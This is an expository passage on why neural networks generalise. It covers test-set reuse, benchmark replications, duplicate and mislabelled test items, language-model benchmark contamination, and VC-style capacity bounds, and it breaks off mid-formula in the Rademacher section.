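# Generalisation in neural networks: classifying unseen data with many free parameters

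## What does it mean for a neural network to generalise?

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, and training sets those numbers using examples. In classification, each example pairs an input with a label, such as a photograph with the word "truck" or an email with the word "spam". The network generalises when what it learned from the training examples lets it correctly label inputs that were not among them. The training examples already have labels, so performance on new inputs is what matters. Training affects that performance only indirectly, because it uses only the training examples.

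### A classifier network

*Benign interpolation and Occam's razor* (Sterkenburg, Herrmann and Romeijn, 2026) introduces the problem using CIFAR-10, a standard collection of 60,000 colour photographs, each 32 by 32 pixels and belonging to one of ten classes (airplanes, cats, ships and so on). A network receives each photograph as a list of 3,072 numbers, three colour values per pixel. The first layer multiplies these numbers by weights, sums the results, adds a constant called a bias, and passes the sum through a simple nonlinear function, such as one that replaces negative values with zero. It repeats this many times with different weights, and each result is a feature of the image. The next layer takes these features as its input. The last layer produces ten scores, and the network assigns the image to the class with the highest score.

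The weights and biases are the network's parameters. A layer that turns *d* numbers into *m* features has *m*(*d* + 1) of them, so a first layer with 1,000 features on CIFAR-10 has about three million, or about 60 for each image in the usual training set of 50,000. The features are learned during training, together with everything else in the network, rather than written by hand.

Training needs a measure of failure, the loss, which is high when the network gives the correct class a low score. A plain count of mistakes would be no use here, because a tiny change in one weight usually leaves the count where it was and so gives no hint of which way to move. The loss does change, smoothly, and gradient descent exploits this: it computes how the loss responds to each parameter and moves every parameter a small step in the direction that lowers it. In the stochastic version that most networks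 use, each step looks at one example or a small batch:

$$w_{t+1} = w_t - \eta_t \nabla \ell(w_t, z_t)$$

Here $w_t$ is the full list of parameters at step $t$, $z_t$ the example used at that step, $\ell$ the loss and $\eta_t$ the step size. Every setting of the parameters is a different classifier, and training is a search through these settings.

### Training error, true error and the gap between them

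Write $h$ for the trained classifier and $S$ for its training set of $n$ examples $(x_i, y_i)$. The training error is the share of those examples that $h$ gets wrong:

$$L_S(h) = \frac{1}{n}\,\#\{\,i : h(x_i) \neq y_i\,\}$$

The true error is the probability that $h$ gets a fresh example wrong, where $D$ stands for the source of the examples, a probability distribution over pairs of inputs and labels:

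$$L_D(h) = P_{(X,Y)\sim D}\,[\,h(X) \neq Y\,]$$

The generalisation gap is the true error minus the training error, $L_D(h) - L_S(h)$. Researchers can't compute the true error exactly because they don't know the data distribution $D$. They estimate this error with the test error, the fraction of examples kept out of training that the network misclassifies.

If a network trained on 50,000 images misclassifies 250 of them, its training error is 0.5%. If it also misclassifies 600 of 10,000 test images, its test error is 6%. The estimated generalisation gap is the difference, 5.5 percentage points.

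*From Approximation to Emergence* (Zhao, 2026) explains why there is a gap even though both sets come from the same source. If we fix the parameters before collecting any data, the gap is zero on average, because each training example is then just another random example. But training picks the parameters because they do well on these particular examples, and part of that success may be luck that does not carry over to new ones. A positive gap means that the training error understates the true error.

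All of this assumes that training examples and future examples are independent draws from one unchanging source, an assumption usually abbreviated "i.i.d." *Statistical Learning Theory* (von Luxburg and Schölkopf, 2008) gives a case where it is reasonable and one where it fails. A large collection of handwritten digits from many different people is a fair sample of handwritten digits. Chemical compounds with known value as drugs are not a fair sample of compounds, because testing is expensive and chemists choose carefully which ones to test. If the source changes between training and use, which researchers call distribution shift, a small gap on the old source guarantees nothing about the new one.

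The theory assumes very little about the source of the data. The input need not even determine the label, so the lowest achievable true error can be well above zero. In an example from von Luxburg and Schölkopf, a classifier must predict a person's sex from height alone, and a person 1.70 metres tall might be male with probability 0.6. Any classifier will then be wrong at least 40% of the time on people of that height, however much data it has.

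A small gap also doesn't prove that a classifier is good. On a task with two equally common classes, a network that mislabels half of the training set and half of the test set has no gap, but it does no better than random guessing. The network with the 5.5-point gap labels 94% of new images correctly. True error is the sum of training error and the gap, and a network is useful only if that sum is small. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf say a classifier "generalises well" when its gap is small, and point out that such a classifier can still make many errors. In looser use, the phrase means low test error.

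### Tables, rules and overfitting

A lookup table is the crudest way to reach zero training error. It stores all 50,000 training images with their labels, returns the stored label when an image matches one of them pixel for pixel, and otherwise returns a guess. New photographs almost never match, so the table is wrong on nine in ten of them, a gap of 90 points between training and test error. A rule can classify new cases without guessing. Sterkenburg and colleagues imagine a shopper who judges mangoes by two numbers, colour and softness, so that every mango is a point in a square. A line across the square, with good mangoes on one side, classifies every mango that could turn up at the market, including those the shopper has never tasted.

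It would be too quick to conclude that storing examples is the fault. The nearest-neighbour classifier also stores its whole training set, but gives each new input the label of the closest stored one, and that small addition turns a table into a rule. Von Luxburg and Schölkopf work through a case where this rule does reasonably well and still overfits. The correct label is +1 for every input, but one label in ten, at random, comes out as −1. The best possible classifier always answers +1 and has a true error of 10%. Nearest neighbour reproduces every training label, wrong ones included, so its training error is zero. On a new input it answers −1 with probability 0.1, because it has copied a wrong label, and the new label is itself −1 with probability 0.1. The two disagree with probability

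$$0.9 \times 0.1 + 0.1 \times 0.9 = 0.18$$

and more data does not help. Now let the 100 nearest neighbours vote. A majority of wrong labels among 100 is very unlikely, so the true error falls to almost 10%, while the training error *rises* from zero to about the same figure.

This is a simple example of overfitting. The single-neighbour classifier fits accidents of its sample, here the random wrong labels, which makes it less accurate on new data. Underfitting is the opposite failure, in which the classifier cannot capture a real pattern and does badly on the training set too. The nearest-neighbour method underfits if every stored example votes each time, because it then gives every input the same label and cannot capture how the label depends on the input. Unlike overfitting, underfitting need not produce a gap between training and test error, which is another reason to look at the error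 itself.

### Why the data cannot settle the matter

Nearest neighbour works when nearby inputs tend to share a label. The training data do not establish that this holds for unseen inputs, so whoever chooses the method is assuming it. Some such assumption is unavoidable, and *Understanding Generalization Requires Universal Induction* (Ebtekar, Hutter and Sutherland, 2026) shows why with an example in which the possible functions can be counted. An unknown function maps each whole number from 0 to 18 to a whole number in the same range. Given that it maps 4 to 4, 8 to 8 and 11 to 11, the task is to predict where it maps 0.

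Most people would answer 0, on the guess that the function is $f_1(x) = x$. But consider

$$f_2(x) = x + (x-4)(x-8)(x-11)$$

with arithmetic that wraps round to 0 after 18. The product vanishes at 4, 8 and 11, so $f_2$ fits the observations as perfectly as $f_1$ does, and it sends 0 to 9. Nor are these the only candidates. Sixteen inputs remain free, each with 19 possible outputs, which leaves $19^{16}$ functions in agreement with the data, about 288 quintillion. They split exactly evenly over the answer: $19^{15}$ of them send 0 to 0, $19^{15}$ send it to 1, and so on up to 18.

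An obvious reason to prefer $f_1$ is that it seems simpler. Ebtekar and colleagues acknowledge the appeal of this answer but ask where it comes from. One way to measure simplicity is by the size of the family a function belongs to. $f_1$ is one of only 361 straight lines $a_1x + a_0$, but $f_2$ also belongs to a family of 361, the functions $x^3 - 4x^2 + a_1x + a_0$, so family size does not distinguish them. Preferring low powers of $x$ would favour $f_1$, but as a general policy it fails badly on other functions that anybody would call simple, such as rounding down to the nearest multiple of ten.

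Inductive bias is whatever makes a learner favour some solutions over others that fit the training data equally well. It is unrelated to the bias parameters in a network's layers. It can be a restriction, as when a learner considers only straight lines and so can never return $f_2$. It can also be a preference, as when a learner allows both a straight line and $f_2$ but chooses the lower power if both fit. Neural networks have both kinds, because the architecture determines which functions are available and the training procedure reaches some of these more readily than others.

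Ebtekar and colleagues argue that experience cannot supply the bias, even when a method has worked on a thousand earlier problems. Those problems are just another training set, so the same counting argument applies to them. Whatever functions turned up before, the possible continuations are split evenly among the candidates for the next function. The paper illustrates this with a toy model of evolution, in which each creature in a huge population computes one fixed function and dies on any day when its answer is wrong. If the starting population contains all functions in equal numbers, the creatures that survive the first three days do no better than chance on a new input on the fourth. Selection does better than chance only if the starting population was already skewed in a helpful way.

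### The no-free-lunch theorem

In the 1990s David Wolpert turned this kind of counting into a theorem about learning algorithms. Sterkenburg and Grünwald (2021), in *The no-free-lunch theorems of supervised learning*, illustrate it with porridge. A bowl of porridge is hot or cold, bright or dull, and smelly or not, which makes eight possible bowls, and each is either tasty or not. If a learner is given the labels of six bowls, four labelings of the other two are still possible. Whatever the learner predicts for those two, it is right on both under one labeling, right on one under two labelings, and wrong on both under one, so its error averaged over the four is one half. The same holds for any other learner, including one that predicts the reverse of every pattern it finds.

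If we average over all possible targets with equal weight and count errors only on inputs outside the training set, every learning algorithm has the same expected error. This error is 1/2 with two classes and (*k* − 1)/*k* with *k* classes, the form given in *No Free Lunch versus Occam's Razor in Supervised Learning* (2011). With ten classes it is 90%, for both a state-of-the-art network and the lookup table. Scientists often choose among algorithms by testing them on data held back from training and keeping the best. Wolpert (2020) concludes in *What is important about the No Free Lunch theorems?* that keeping the worst does equally well, on average over all targets.

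The tie between all algorithms depends almost entirely on the equal weighting. Treating every target as equally likely means treating the label of each new input as a coin toss, unconnected to any earlier label. Sterkenburg and Grünwald conclude that this assumption amounts to saying that learning is impossible, and that a tie under it has little significance. *Does Your Neural Network Extrapolate?* (2026) states more bluntly that no real machine-learning problem fits the assumption.

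Random labels are almost always incompressible, meaning that no description of them is much shorter than the full list. Goldblum, Finzi and colleagues (2023), in *The No Free Lunch Theorem, Kolmogorov Complexity*, used trained networks to compress the labels of CIFAR-10 and several unrelated tabular datasets. Even counting the bits needed to describe the network itself, the labels of CIFAR-10 and most of the tabular datasets took far less space than a plain list, which would be very unlikely if the labels were random.

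Wolpert replies, fairly as far as it goes, that showing that the real world weights targets unequally does not by itself favour any particular algorithm, since the weighting might suit a rival. He never claimed that the weighting was equal. Compressible labels partly answer him, because they favour learners biased towards compressible functions. But they do not prove that future problems will be compressible too, and by Ebtekar and colleagues' argument, no amount of past data could.

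Sterkenburg and Grünwald regard a weaker claim, which needs no averaging, as the real lesson: for every algorithm that works from data alone, there is some situation in which it does badly and another algorithm does well. In a textbook version that they cite, the learner trains on no more than half of the possible inputs, and there is always a target on which its expected true error is at least a quarter while some other learner makes no errors. There is therefore no universal learner, but *The Geometry of Statistical Feature Learning in Mean-Field Langevin Dynamics* (2026) observes that one method can still succeed on many problems that people care about, provided those problems share structure that the method can pick up. When a network does well on new photographs, then, its inductive bias must suit photographs, and an explanation of its success has to identify both the bias and the structure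 in the images that the bias fits.

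## How is the gap measured, and how far can a test score be trusted?

Researchers can tell whether a network's inductive bias suits a task only by testing the network on examples that played no part in its training. They therefore usually split their labelled examples at random into training, validation and test sets. Gradient descent adjusts the network's parameters using the training set. Researchers use the validation set to choose hyperparameters, the settings that gradient descent doesn't adjust, such as the number of layers, the step size and the length of training. They train a network for each combination worth trying, keep the one with the lowest validation error, and then measure its error once on the test set.

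The selected model's validation error is not a reliable final figure because, like training error, it may be low partly by luck. *Overtuning in Hyperparameter Optimization* (2025), which covers experiments with several learning algorithms and datasets, found that this kind of luck did no harm in about 60% of tuning runs and some harm in the rest. The textbook *Patterns, predictions, and actions* (2021) advises keeping the test set in a "vault" until the analysis is over.

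When data are scarce, a single validation set may be too small to tell good settings from lucky ones. Cross-validation helps by using every example for both training and validation. In the five-fold version, the researcher splits the data into five parts, trains five networks, each on a different set of four parts, measures each network's error on the part left out of its training, and averages the results. This takes five training runs instead of one, and the average describes the training recipe rather than any one of the five networks. Anyone who picks hyperparameters this way still needs a separate test set for the final error estimate.

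A learning curve plots training and validation error against the number of training examples or training steps. If the two curves have met at a high error, the network is underfitting and more data will not help much. If training error is low and validation error is well above it but still falling as the training set grows, more data will probably help.

Two runs of the same recipe also produce different networks, because training starts from random weights and takes the examples in random order. Both depend on the seed, the number that starts the random-number generator. If a researcher runs each of two recipes only once, the difference in their scores may come from the seeds. *On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* (2026) points out that published differences in performance can arise purely from randomness. The usual remedy is to repeat each recipe with several seeds and report the average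 and spread of the scores.

### How much of a test score is chance?

Fix a network $h$ before looking at a test set of $m$ examples, and write $L_T(h)$ for its test error. Each test example is then an independent trial that the network fails with probability $L_D(h)$, the true error. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far the observed share of failures can stray from that probability:

$$P\big(|L_T(h) - L_D(h)| \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq 2e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$$

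For 95% confidence, set the right-hand side to 0.05 and solve for $\varepsilon$. With 10,000 test images,

$$\varepsilon = \sqrt{\frac{\ln(2/0.05)}{2 \times 10{,}000}} \approx 0.0136$$

so the true error lies within about 1.4 points of the test error. The same margin applies to the generalisation gap, because the training error is a plain count with no uncertainty in it. The margin shrinks as $1/\sqrt{m}$, so halving it takes four times as many test images.

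The formula does not include the number of parameters, so a network with a billion parameters gets the same margin of error as a straight line, provided that nobody used the test set to build the network. This guarantee does not apply to the training error, and bounds that don't use a test set need other tools.

Hoeffding's inequality is also conservative, because it has to hold for every possible true error, including 50%, where chance variation is largest. For an error of 5% on 10,000 test images, the binomial distribution gives a standard deviation of $\sqrt{0.05 \times 0.95 / 10{,}000}$, or 0.22 percentage points, and a 95% interval of about 0.4 points either way. A reported improvement of 0.1 points on CIFAR-10 is well within that interval.

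Suppose a researcher trains 1,000 networks without touching the test set, tests them all, and keeps the one with the lowest test error. The chance that at least one of the 1,000 test errors is off by $\varepsilon$ or more is at most 1,000 times the chance for a single network. Setting $2{,}000\,e^{-2m\varepsilon^2}$ to 0.05 gives a margin of about 2.3 points, which holds for all the networks at once, including the one kept. Testing a thousand times as many networks would widen the margin by less than one point, because the margin depends on the number of networks only through its logarithm.

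### Using one test set many times

That calculation requires all 1,000 networks to exist before the first test. In practice, a researcher tests one network, looks at the score and uses it to design the next. *Rip van Winkle's Razor* (2021) identifies this feedback as the source of concern, since there is little reason to doubt a score from 10,000 test examples if they had no influence on the network's design.

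A toy case shows how misleading a test error can be when test scores are used to build the classifier. In a task with two classes, 1,000 classifiers label every input by coin toss, so each has a true error of 50%. On 10,000 test examples, their test errors scatter around 50% with a standard deviation of half a point, and the best reaches about 48.4%, which is inside the 2.3-point margin. If every classifier that got more than half of the test examples wrong has all its answers reversed, each of the 1,000 is right on about 50.4% of the test examples. A majority vote combines these small chance advantages into a test error of about 40%. On new inputs the vote is still wrong half the time, so the estimate is off by about ten points, although nobody saw a test label.

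*On Hyperparameter Tuning on the Test Set* reports that tuning on the test set is common practice, and suggests that researchers may consider it fair as long as every competitor does the same. By the late 2010s, researchers had been testing new networks on the same 10,000 CIFAR-10 images for almost a decade, so there was reason to fear that much of the apparent progress was illusory.

Recht, Roelofs and colleagues (2019), in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?*, checked this by building new test sets for CIFAR-10 and for ImageNet, a much larger collection of photographs in 1,000 classes. They followed the original procedures as closely as they could. For CIFAR-10, they took 2,000 new images from the same source collection, and two of the researchers did the labelling, which students had done for the original. For ImageNet, they gathered photographs uploaded to Flickr in a similar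 period, paid crowd workers to pick out the ones that showed each class, and kept 10,000. The new sets are called CIFAR-10.1 and ImageNetV2.

Every network did worse on them. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 on ImageNet, where the authors put the loss at about five years of progress. Write $T$ and $D$ for the old test set and its source, and $T'$ and $D'$ for the new ones. The rise in error then has three parts:

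$$L_{T'} - L_T = (L_D - L_T) + (L_{D'} - L_D) + (L_{T'} - L_{D'})$$

The first bracket is overfitting to the old test set, the second is distribution shift, meaning a difference between the two sources, and the third is chance in drawing the new set. Chance accounts for at most about one percentage point on ImageNet. The rest comes from overfitting and distribution shift, and testing a single network can't show how much each contributes.

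Comparing many networks gives evidence against overfitting to the test set as the cause of the drop, because later networks increased their lead over older ones on new images. Later networks came out of more rounds of tuning, so overfitting should have inflated their original scores more, and their lead should have shrunk. On CIFAR-10, an older network, cudaconvnet, fell from 88.5% to 77.5%, while a later one, a wide residual network, fell from 95.9% to 89.7%, so the lead grew from 7.4 points to 12.2. Across all the networks, each point gained on the old test set corresponded to a gain of about 1.7 points on the new CIFAR-10 images and 1.1 on the new ImageNet images, and the rankings hardly changed.

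Recht and colleagues therefore attribute the drop in accuracy to a shift in the images, and a further experiment makes this plausible. Each photograph has a selection rate, the fraction of crowd workers who selected it. In the main ImageNet replication the average rate was 73%, close to the 71% for the original images, and average accuracy was 11.8 points lower than on the originals. On a second set from the same pool, with an average rate of 85%, accuracy was only 3.2 points lower than on the originals, and on a third, at 93%, it was 2.1 points higher. All three sets contain correctly labelled photographs from Flickr, yet accuracy varies by 14 points between them.

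A subtle change in how people clean a dataset can therefore cause a drop this large, and many networks are used on data that has shifted far more. It is less clear which change caused the drop here. The main replication matched the originals' selection rate but was still much harder, and the authors could not say what made its images hard. They also concede that reusing the original test set might have inflated every network's score by the same amount, which would leave the rankings and the slope unchanged. Ruling that out would require a second test set from exactly the same source as the first.

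In competitions on the platform Kaggle, contestants receive the test inputs without labels and submit predictions for all of them. Kaggle publishes scores on a random part of the test set during the competition and reveals scores on the private remainder only at the end. Contestants can adapt to the public part but get no feedback from the private part, and both normally come from the same source. Roelofs, Fridovich-Keil and colleagues (2019), in *A Meta-Analysis of Overfitting in Machine Learning*, compared the two scores in 120 competitions with at least 1,000 submissions each.

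In the 34 competitions that Kaggle scored by accuracy, public and private scores mostly agreed closely, even in one with 35,247 submissions. Among the top tenth of submissions, where adaptation should be strongest, the typical discrepancy was about one percentage point or less. Five competitions had larger discrepancies. Four of these had very small test sets. One had 90 public examples, and another had about 4,000 brain recordings that were far from independent because they came from only seven people. In the fifth, the test set was not split randomly into public and private parts. Under a stricter statistical check, some discrepancies were larger than chance would produce, most often among the top submissions, so a little overfitting probably occurred. Roelofs and colleagues suggest using at least 10,000 test examples to protect against it.

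Recht and colleagues offer two explanations for why reusing the test set did so much less harm in practice than in the coin-tossing example, but don't choose between them. Researchers may learn little from the test set beyond whether a new network beats the best so far, whereas the vote used every classifier's score, including the bad ones. Or the networks may be too similar for any to score much better than the others by luck, and those tested on CIFAR-10 did share many of their errors. Under either explanation, a heavily used image benchmark is still good for comparing networks, but less good for estimating how often one will be wrong on new photographs.

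### Copies and wrong labels

A random split keeps the test set apart from the training set only if the collection has no duplicates. *Do We Train on Test Data?* (2019) reports that 286 CIFAR-10 test images have a near-copy in the training set and another 39 have one elsewhere in the test set, which together make up 3.25% of the test set. In CIFAR-100, which has 100 narrower classes, the share is about 10%, including 891 test images with a copy in the training set. A 110-layer network had an error rate of 0% on the copied CIFAR-10 images and 5.3% on the full test set. On CIFAR-100, the rates were 2.9% and 26.1%.

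From these numbers, we can calculate that the CIFAR-10 error would be 5.5% instead of 5.3% without the 286 copied images, a negligible change next to the accuracy drops on CIFAR-10.1. Removing the copies from CIFAR-100 would raise its error from 26.1% to 28.4%, a difference larger than many published improvements.

Test labels can also be wrong. *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks* (2021) used an algorithm to flag suspicious labels in ten popular test sets, then had people check them. On average, at least 3.3% of the labels were wrong. If 3.3% of a test set's labels are wrong, a classifier that is always right will have a measured error of 3.3%, and one that reproduces the labellers' mistakes could score better. Removing or correcting the bad labels did not change how models ranked on these benchmarks.

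### Test questions in the training data of language models

Language models are neural networks trained to predict text, and their training data include much of the public web. Many of their benchmarks are lists of questions and answers that anyone can download. If a test set ends up in the training data, which researchers call contamination, the score no longer estimates the error on unseen questions. *Toward a theory of Evaluability* (2026) describes this risk as much larger for language models than for image classifiers.

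Most developers keep their training data secret, so outsiders look for indirect signs that a model has already seen the test questions. *Test of Time* (2025) describes two common approaches: altering the questions to see whether performance drops, and comparing performance on questions from before and after the training data's cutoff date. A third approach is to write new questions in the style of the old ones. In *A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic* (2024), the worst-affected model scored 43.7% on a well-known set of school arithmetic problems and 35.7% on new ones.

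A better way to measure how much a leaked test raises scores is to leak one deliberately. In *Test Set Contamination of Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small models of up to 344 million parameters from scratch on web text, adding between 0 and 3,162 copies of a test set of 5,000 competition mathematics problems. Up to ten copies made almost no difference to the share of problems solved, but at around 100 copies that share rose sharply to its maximum. The gain vanished when the researchers reworded the problems or changed the numbers, so the models had memorised solutions without learning any mathematics. More training on fresh text weakened the effect. *How Much Can We Forget about Data Contamination?* (2024) reports that the effect fades similarly in larger models, and that the amount of text needed to forget grows in proportion to the number of parameters.

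Test questions leaked late in training need far fewer repetitions to inflate a score. In *On The Fragility of Benchmark Contamination Detection in Reasoning Models* (2025), three passes over six benchmarks during fine-tuning (further training on a smaller, chosen dataset) raised a seven-billion-parameter model's average score from 42.5% to 53.3%. In *Contamination Inflates Scores but Rarely Reorders Large Language Model Leaderboards*, Xiao and Cheng (2026) analysed models that others had deliberately fine-tuned on test questions. These models scored about 19 points higher on the original wording than on a paraphrase, after correcting for paraphrases that were harder.

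But rewording does not always expose a leak. In *LeakScale*, Singh (2026) wrote 2,048 programming tasks with four possible answers each, where the right answer depends on an arbitrary fact that nobody could deduce from the task. Singh trained one copy of a model on the facts for half of the tasks and a second copy on the facts for the other half, so every task served as its own control. Exposure raised accuracy by 3.2 to 10.7 points on the original tasks and by 2.8 to 10.3 points on reworded or restructured versions. Xiao and Cheng found that comparing scores on original and paraphrased wording also failed to detect leaks in models fine-tuned on paraphrased test questions.

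Such near-equivalents are common in real training data. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (*Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, 2026) searched the public training data of the model Olmo 3 for items that share no wording with a test question but teach its solution. They found at least one for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 76% of a set of harder programming problems. No single standard filter removed more than 6.5% of the matches. The researchers then fine-tuned models on data that included synthetic equivalents of half the questions in a reasoning benchmark. These equivalents made up about four in 10,000 items, the rate the researchers estimated for real data. Accuracy on the other half of the questions rose by 10 to 11 percentage points.

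That is real generalisation by the definition used so far, since the models had not seen those questions in any form. But the gains from such training mostly did not carry over to related benchmarks, though the comparison benchmarks were imperfect. A model can have a low true error on one style of question and still have much less general ability than people infer from its score.

Recent models show clear signs of having seen test problems in training. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) examines a benchmark of 500 real software problems. OpenAI probed three models, one each from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google, and all three could reproduce the official fix or the exact task text for some of the problems. Reviewers also found serious flaws in 59.4% of the 138 problems that an earlier model often failed, which is at least 16% of the whole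 benchmark. Many of these flaws were tests that reject correct solutions. OpenAI has stopped reporting scores on the benchmark.

For *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026), researchers gave four publicly available models a few solved examples and a test question, and let them keep writing after the answer. Some went on to write out other questions from the same test set, word for word and with the answers. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, from the Chinese company Baidu, recited 96% of the programming benchmark HumanEval in this way, including a typing error in the original. The researchers then recomputed each model's average over 20 benchmarks, counting every recited question as wrong:

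| Model | Original average | Recited questions counted as wrong |
|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base | 85.2 | 68.6 |
| MiMo-V2.5-Base | 80.0 | 75.0 |
| Hy3-preview-Base | 79.9 | 78.6 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash-Base | 78.0 | 76.5 |

The model in first place drops to last. Its 16.6-point loss may overstate the inflation, because it could surely have answered some of the recited questions without having seen them. The method could also understate the inflation, because it misses any leak that the model does not recite exactly.

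This reversal seems to conflict with the main result of Xiao and Cheng, who ranked 47 public models on original and on paraphrased questions and got almost the same order both times, with a correlation of 0.997. But their models date from around 2024 and appear to have benefited from leaks to a similar degree, which raises all scores together. In their simulations, the order began to change noticeably only when half of the models had an unfair advantage of about 16 points on half of the questions. Leaks as uneven as those in the table can therefore put the wrong model first, which years of reusing CIFAR-10 did not do.

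## Why should many free parameters make generalisation hard?

The worry about having many parameters is older than neural networks, and it arises even when fitting a curve to a few measurements. Suppose a quantity is a linear function of $x$ and is measured at $x = 0, 1, 2, \ldots, 10$. Ten of the measurements are exact, and the one at $x = 5$ is too high by 1. A polynomial of degree 10 has eleven coefficients, enough to pass through all eleven points. But fitting the bad measurement makes the curve wrong elsewhere. At $x = 0.5$ the curve is 4.9 too high, and at $x = 11$, one step past the data, it is 462 too low. A straight line has only two coefficients and can't pass through every point, but the line with the smallest sum of squared errors is only about 0.09 too high everywhere.

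The polynomial is flexible enough to fit the mistake along with the real pattern, and a network with millions of weights is far more flexible. Classical learning theory formalises this concern in terms of how many different classifiers the learner can choose from.

### Counting classifiers

The margin that Hoeffding's inequality gave for a test set does not apply to the training error. Training searches a huge number of classifiers for one that fits the data, and some fit by luck. Suppose 20 training labels are coin tosses. A given classifier gets all 20 right with probability one in 1,048,576, but among 1,048,576 classifiers that guess independently, there is a 63% chance that at least one does. If one does, a learner that picks it has a training error of zero and a true error of 50%.

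The classical remedy is a guarantee that covers every classifier the learner might return. Let there be $M$ of them, listed before anyone sees the data. For each one, the one-sided form of Hoeffding's inequality is

$$P\big(L_D(h) - L_S(h) \geq \varepsilon\big) \leq e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$$

The chance that at least one of the $M$ is this misleading is at most $M$ times as large. Setting $M e^{-2n\varepsilon^2}$ equal to a small probability $\delta$ and solving for $\varepsilon$ gives the finite-class bound. With probability at least $1 - \delta$, every classifier on the list satisfies

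$$L_D(h) - L_S(h) \leq \sqrt{\frac{\ln M + \ln(1/\delta)}{2n}}$$

Only the logarithm of $M$ matters, as with many networks tested on one test set, but $M$ grows exponentially with the number of parameters. A computer commonly stores each parameter in 32 bits, so a network with $p$ parameters has up to $2^{32p}$ settings, and $\ln M$ is at most $32p \ln 2$.

Take a CIFAR-10 network with 1,649,402 parameters, which is small by current standards, and 50,000 training images. Then $\ln M$ is about 36.6 million. The term $\ln(1/\delta)$ is only 3 for 95% confidence, so we can ignore it:

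$$\sqrt{\frac{36{,}600{,}000}{2 \times 50{,}000}} \approx 19$$

A gap cannot exceed 1, so a bound of 19 is useless. To guarantee a gap of at most 10 percentage points, $n$ would have to be about $36{,}600{,}000 / (2 \times 0.1^2)$, or 1.8 billion images. With 50,000 images, the same guarantee holds only for networks with up to about 45 parameters.

More careful counting still leaves the bound too large to be useful. Storing each parameter in 8 bits instead of 32 only halves it, to 9.6. Many settings also compute the same function, because the features within a layer can be reordered without changing the output. A layer of 1,000 features has 1,000! orderings, but removing these duplicates takes only about 5,900 off the logarithm of the count, which is 36.6 million.

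A sharper bound holds when the training error is exactly zero. A classifier whose true error exceeds $\varepsilon$ classifies $n$ examples correctly with probability at most $(1-\varepsilon)^n \leq e^{-\varepsilon n}$. Zhao shows that the same sum over $M$ classifiers then limits the true error to $(\ln M + \ln(1/\delta))/n$. Because this has no square root, it is a much better bound when the values are small. Here the bound is 732, and guaranteeing 10% error would still take 366 million images.

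### Counting labelings

If the parameters are real numbers, $M$ is infinite and the bound no longer limits the error. In 1971 Vladimir Vapnik and Alexey Chervonenkis published a way to avoid this problem. Two classifiers that agree on every point in a sample have the same error on it, so it is enough to count the different labelings of the sample that a class of classifiers can produce.

A class of classifiers *shatters* a set of $m$ points if, for each of the $2^m$ ways to assign them two labels, some classifier in the class produces that labeling. The VC dimension is the size of the largest set that the class can shatter. Straight lines in the plane shatter any three points that form a triangle, since a line can separate any corner from the other two. They cannot shatter any set of four points. If one point lies inside the triangle formed by the others, no line separates it from all three.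 If the four form a quadrilateral, no line separates one pair of opposite corners from the other pair. If three of the points are in a row, no line separates the middle one from the other two. The VC dimension of lines in the plane is therefore 3. In $d$ dimensions, flat boundaries have a VC dimension of $d + 1$, which is also their number of parameters.

The number of parameters and the VC dimension can differ. Zhao gives the example of classifiers that label $x$ by the sign of $\sin(ax)$. They have only one parameter, $a$, but their VC dimension is infinite because a sine wave of high enough frequency can match any labeling of suitably placed points.

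A finite VC dimension $k$ limits the number of labelings that even an infinite class can produce on a sample of $n$ points. Once $n$ exceeds $k$, this number no longer doubles with each new point and is at most $(en/k)^k$, which grows as a power of $n$. A set of 100 points in the plane has $2^{100}$ possible labelings, about $10^{30}$, but lines can produce at most 166,751 of them.

True error still depends on all possible inputs, so counting labelings of the sample alone is not enough. The proof gets round this by imagining a second sample of $n$ examples and using the error on it in place of the true error. Now only $2n$ points are involved, and the class produces a limited number of labelings of them. For each labeling, the proof swaps examples at random between the two samples. It is very unlikely that nearly all of the mistakes land in the second sample, and adding up these small probabilities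 gives a bound of the same form as before:

$$L_D(h) \leq L_S(h) + \sqrt{\frac{C\,(k \ln(n/k) + \ln(1/\delta))}{n}}$$

where $C$ is a constant. The VC dimension has taken over the role of the logarithm of $M$.

For networks built from ReLU units, which replace negative values with zero, Bartlett, Harvey and colleagues (2017), in *Nearly-tight VC-dimension and pseudodimension bounds for piecewise linear neural networks*, worked out this number almost exactly. Let $V(W, L)$ be the largest VC dimension of any such network with $W$ parameters and $L$ layers. There are constants $c$ and $C$ for which

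$$c\,W L \log(W/L) \;\leq\; V(W,L) \;\leq\; C\,W L \log W$$

When a network has far fewer layers than parameters, as practical networks do, the two bounds differ only by a constant factor. Capacity therefore grows slightly faster than the number of parameters, and also in proportion to depth. In networks of threshold units, whose output jumps between two values, the VC dimension grows as $W \log W$ regardless of depth.

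The proof of the lower limit shows where the extra capacity comes from. Each input is a pair of numbers $(j, i)$, and for each value of $j$ the network contains one weight $a_j$, a binary fraction whose $i$-th digit is the label of the pair $(j, i)$. The first layer selects $a_j$, the following layers extract its digits a few at a time, and the network outputs digit $i$. Changing the digits can produce any labeling, so the network shatters the whole set of pairs. Extra layers can read more digits from each weight. The weights thus act as a lookup table, and the proof requires only that such weights exist, not that gradient descent would find them. It also assumes unlimited precision. A 32-bit weight can hold at most 32 labels, which caps the VC dimension of the 1,649,402-parameter network at 52.8 million.

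The VC bound is useful only when the training set is larger than the VC dimension, so Zhao puts the minimum training set size at about one example per parameter. The CIFAR-10 network has 33 parameters per training example.

### Fitting coin tosses

VC dimension depends on the most favourable set of points for shattering, and real photographs may be nothing like that set. Rademacher complexity uses inputs from the actual source instead. For each training example, toss a coin and write $\sigma_i = +1$ for heads and $-1$ for tails. Then look for the classifier in the class $H$ whose mistakes line up best with the tosses:

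$$R_n(H) = \frac{1}{n}\,E\Big[\max_{h \in H} \big|\sigma_1 e_1(h) + \dots + \sigma_n e_n(h)\big|\Big]$$

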